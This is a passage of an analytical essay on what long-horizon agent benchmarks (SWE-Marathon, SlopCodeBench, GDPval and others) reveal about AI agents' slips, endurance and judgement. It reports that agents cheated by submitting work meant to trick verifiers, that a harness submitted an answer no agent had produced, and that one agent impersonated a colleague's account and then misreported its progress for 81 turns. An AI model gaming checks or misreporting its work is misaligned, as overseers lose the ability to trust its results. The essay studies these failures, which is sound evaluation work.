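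Bercovich suggests checking whether failed runs broke down where the author expected the difficulty to be. ShellBench's dinner task would not pass this check. It was supposed to be hard because it required reconciling conflicting records, but most failed attempts merely left out their sources.

### How easily slips disappear

Critics can also argue that slips are a passing weakness, because a script, more computation or a better harness removes them.

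An agent that can run code can write a program for repetitive work, such as the hundred renames. A test that forbids code measures a weakness few users will encounter. If the agent could have written a script but does the work by hand and makes an error, the real mistake was one of judgement in choosing that method.

More computation also helps. Suppose an agent doing the hundred renames by hand makes errors 1% of the time. If it does each rename three times and keeps the answer that comes up at least twice, the error rate falls to 0.03%, and the chance of getting all hundred right rises from 37% to 97%, for three times the computation. Voting can't fix misunderstandings that recur on every attempt, but if these cause a tenth of the errors, the agent still gets all hundred right 88% of the time.

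Reducing slips through training takes far more computation. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much computation in training. By the same formula, cutting it tenfold would take about three million times as much. These figures are rough because the formula treats every token as an independent chance to go wrong, but they suggest that a developer would do better to add checks than to wait for a larger model.

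The evidence on harnesses is mixed. In a survey of research on long tasks, Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, but they consider it an open question how much of the ability belongs to the model and how much to the harness. A harness can also cause failures. In a study of failed agent runs, Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had produced. Yet on ShellBench the choice of harness made little difference on average, so changing it does not reliably improve results.

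### What one slip costs

Defenders of premise 5 can reply that much paid work has many stages, and that one slip can spoil the whole job. The economist Michael Kremer described this kind of work in his O-ring theory of production, named after the rubber seal whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his model, the quality of the stages multiplies, so poor work at one stage lowers the value of good work at the others.

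Kremer's model implies that reliability in one part of a job, such as bookkeeping, becomes more valuable as the other parts improve. Suppose a job has ten stages, and one of them improves from a 90% success rate to 99%. If the other nine each succeed 90% of the time, the improvement raises success on the whole job from 35% to 38%. If they each succeed 99% of the time, it raises success from 82% to 90%.

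Some paid work tolerates small errors. A mistake on one hotel receipt costs a company a few dollars, and somebody can correct it the following month, so scoring that gives no credit unless every receipt is right is too strict for an expenses claim. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5 met every requirement on only about 3% of tasks, but a manager might still have found many of its other documents useful after some corrections. Where one slip would be a disaster, organisations use second signatures, checklists and audits instead of relying on a single careful worker, and an agent that does such work should have similar checks.

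Fogelson and colleagues use two programmers to show when small errors matter. One reviews an agent's code every few hours, so once the agent is right nearly every time over that interval, further improvement hardly helps her. The other wants to leave an agent alone for as long as possible. Every cut in the error rate lets him give it longer tasks, so better bookkeeping always helps him.

Bookkeeping failures therefore matter to people who want to leave agents unsupervised, especially when a slip would do serious harm and be hard to reverse. They are weak evidence about whether an agent can reason. A buyer who cares about slips can measure them more cheaply by counting errors on separate items than by running one long task. A low score caused by slips should not reassure a safety team much, because someone determined to misuse the model could remove many of the slips by running each stage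 three times.

### Do agents wear out?

People do worse as a mental task goes on, and some sustain their performance better than others. In a field experiment in Indian primary schools, Christina Brown and colleagues gave pupils regular practice in thinking for long, unbroken stretches. Their performance then declined less over the course of a test, even when the practice was games with no school content. Endurance in people thus seems to be a distinct ability that can improve with practice.

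The comparison with AI agents is limited because software can restart an agent in seconds, which nobody can do for a tired pupil. An agent's lack of endurance matters only if restarting it would lose something it needs or leave the cause of the problem in place.

SWE-Marathon tests agents on 20 very long projects, such as porting Kubernetes, a system for managing large groups of servers, to the programming language Rust, or building a copy of the chat program Slack. Desai and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each project, and they give agents 2 to 10 hours. They tried 13 combinations of model and harness, with five runs per task, for 1,300 runs. No combination completed more than 30% of its runs. The average run used 27.2 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of these tokens. Most of the rest came from the harness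 sending the record of the run back to the model with every request.

In the open-source harness Terminus 2, none of the 71 scored runs that used compaction, where the harness summarises the agent's work, succeeded, compared with 8.9% of those that didn't. This is unlikely to be chance, because about six of the 71 should have passed if compaction made no difference. Agents may forget something important when their work is summarised, which would be a clear lack of endurance.

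But the figures don't show that compaction caused the failures. Peng and colleagues point out that it may simply be a sign that a run was already failing. A harness compacts a run when the record gets too long, which happens more often when the task is large or the agent is stuck. Three of the seven models that ran in Terminus 2 also have context windows of about 200,000 to 260,000 tokens, while the others have a million. Those three will reach the limit sooner, so if they are also weaker, compaction will coincide with failure even if the summaries are perfect. Runs can also succeed with compaction, since MirrorCode's agents rebuilt large programs in runs that relied on it.

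A researcher could test whether compaction causes failures by saving a run halfway, while the full record still fits in the context window, and making two copies. Both would have the same files and time limit, but one would continue with the full record and the other with a summary. If the copies with summaries succeeded less often over many runs, that would show that compaction was causing failures.

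Other signs of decline have the same problem. Desai and colleagues ranked each task's runs by tokens used, and 11.3% of the lowest fifth passed, compared with 8.3% of the highest. If each fifth contains about 260 runs, this gap is barely larger than its standard error of 2.6 points. Repetition has a much stronger link with failure. In the harness Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% among runs with the least repetition of identical actions to 3.2% among those with the most. Two other harnesses showed the same pattern, and one run in Terminus 2 repeated the same action 877 times in a row. But an agent may well repeat itself because it has run out of ideas, so repetition may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. Harness developers could easily interrupt such loops, but the agent might still fail.

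The researchers also had GPT-5.5 classify why agents failed. The table covers the 526 failures that GPT-5.5 could attribute to the agent, which came from about half of the tasks.

| Reason for failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The code didn't work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 4.0% |

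These categories describe how a run ended, so they don't separate bookkeeping, endurance and judgement. Nearly half of the failures involved running out of time or cheating, neither of which shows that the agent couldn't have done the work. Nobody told the agents how much time they had, but telling them may not help much, since Bercovich reports that agents behaved irrationally towards the end when Terminal-Bench tried countdown warnings. Across all 1,300 runs, agents cheated by handing in work meant to trick the verifier in 26.0% of runs with GPT-5.5 and 0.5% of runs with Claude Opus 4.7. The verifiers caught every such attempt that the researchers identified.

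SWE-Marathon is therefore good evidence that agents seldom finish projects of this size within a few hours, but weak evidence that they get worse as they work.

### Code that becomes harder to extend

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of endurance because its agents have to build on their own earlier code. It has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches program files. The tool starts with plain text searches in Python files, later has to recognise patterns in a program's structure, and finally has to support three more languages. An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone will have to redo much of it.

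At each checkpoint, the agent gets only the new requirements and the files it has already produced. It does not see the hidden tests or the earlier conversation. A checkpoint counts as solved if the program passes all its tests, including those from earlier checkpoints.

None of the 15 models in the study solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 14.8% of the 196 checkpoints. Its score rises to 28.1% if the tests from earlier checkpoints don't count, so at nearly half of the checkpoints where it met all the new requirements, its program failed an earlier test. Newer models do little better than older ones when the earlier tests count.

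Performance also fell as the problems went on. The programs passed all the tests of main functionality at 64.6% of first checkpoints and 35.5% of last ones. A growing conversation history can't explain the decline, since every checkpoint began with a fresh conversation. Either the agents' earlier code made later work more difficult, or the later checkpoints were harder. The results don't show which, because the agents never started a late checkpoint from clean code. ChainSWE made that comparison for bug fixes and found that agents did much worse when they built on their own earlier fixes.

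Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. They define erosion as the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with many branches, which programmers find hard to change safely. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. Erosion increased in 77% of agents' attempts, but in only 53% of 473 open-source projects written largely by people. It also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. The comparison of speed is probably unfair to the agents, because each checkpoint requires a whole new feature, while a step in a human project may change only a few lines.

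Another experiment in the study casts doubt on the idea that eroded code caused the later failures. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid clutter and needless complexity, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average of 0.34, but the share of checkpoints it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The extra instructions may have distracted the model, and eight checkpoints may be too few for the benefits of clean code to appear. Still, the failures probably have more to do with missed requirements than with untidy code.

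Failures of endurance matter if the agent's own work causes them. A harness can clear a cluttered conversation, but that doesn't fix a flawed database design the agent left in the files last week. Software teams and offices build on earlier work all the time, so this weakness would cause real problems in practice, and tests that start from a clean state can't reveal it. Premise 5 is therefore strongest for this kind of failure, although ChainSWE is much better evidence for it than SWE-Marathon or SlopCodeBench. If the cause is instead the length of the record, the weakness matters much less, because better software may soon remove it.

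### Bad decisions that surface late

A failure near the end of a run may look like a lack of endurance even though it began with a bad decision near the start. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically occurred early, and its effect became visible only after another 67% of the run.

In one run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Its mistake was renaming an account instead of looking up the right colleague, and it then never checked whether its message had arrived. Someone who read only the last 50 turns would think the agent had stalled from exhaustion.

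Wang and colleagues also asked whether returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to avoid the failure. This was true of 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the agent had a faulty plan or rule that it would have followed again. These 56 failures fit a lack of judgement better than a lack of endurance. But an AI model made these assessments, and most of the runs were short. In the main source of runs, the median was 33 steps for one system and nine for the other. The balance may be different in projects that take many hours.

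Failures of judgement matter for almost any claim a test author might make, because neither voting among repeated attempts nor starting afresh will correct them. It is less clear whether they justify long tasks. Bercovich asks why a task with 95 parts shouldn't be cut to the five that agents find hard. For many tasks, the shorter version would be the better test, because it is cheaper to run and slips are less likely to obscure the result.

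Some decisions can't be tested separately from the larger job, however. An agent may know how to check that a message was delivered when asked, but fail to realise during a long job that it should check. The same is true of choosing what to do first, noticing that a plan has stopped working and deciding when the work is finished. Tests of these abilities need some length, but not hundreds of routine items. A test author can add or remove routine items to see whether they matter. If removing them doesn't change the success rate, they add cost without making the task harder.

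### From the test to the job

Premise 5 depends on whether scores carry over to real work. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than those that followed. He suspects that benchmarks systematically miss some of the complexity of long real-world jobs. Burnham thinks people expect too much of benchmarks. A high GPQA score shows that a model can answer self-contained science questions, but it can't show how much that helps a scientist.

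GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, illustrates the problem. OpenAI presented it as something like an early indicator of automation. When Epoch AI recorded the podcast, before MirrorCode came out, the best models had nearly saturated GDPval, but Adamczewski saw no matching change in productivity statistics. Burnham points out that GDPval's tasks are self-contained, since the model receives the documents it needs and produces a report or a similar file. His colleague Florian Brand compares this to fixing a single bug, which AI systems do well even though they haven't replaced programmers.

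One explanation for the gap is that GDPval leaves out what long and messy tasks add, such as finding the relevant information, keeping track of a project for weeks and dealing with earlier mistakes. If so, models that fail long tasks lack abilities that matter. But companies may also be slow to reorganise their work around a new tool, so statistics would lag even if the models could do the jobs. A better test would be to give several models real work in the same office and check whether scores on long tasks predict their usefulness better than scores on short ones.

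The Remote Labor Index, by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests models on 240 freelance projects, including some from Upwork. People compare the AI's work with the freelancer's accepted version and judge whether the customer would have accepted the AI's. According to Burnham, models were nowhere near saturating this test and often failed dramatically. One model, asked to draw the Superman logo in a graphics program, submitted an unrecognisable blob.

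The Remote Labor Index shows that paid work can stay hard for AI, but it doesn't show that length is the reason. Most of its jobs call for images or other media, so models may fail them because they see and draw poorly. A customer would care about such failures, but they have little to do with endurance or bookkeeping.
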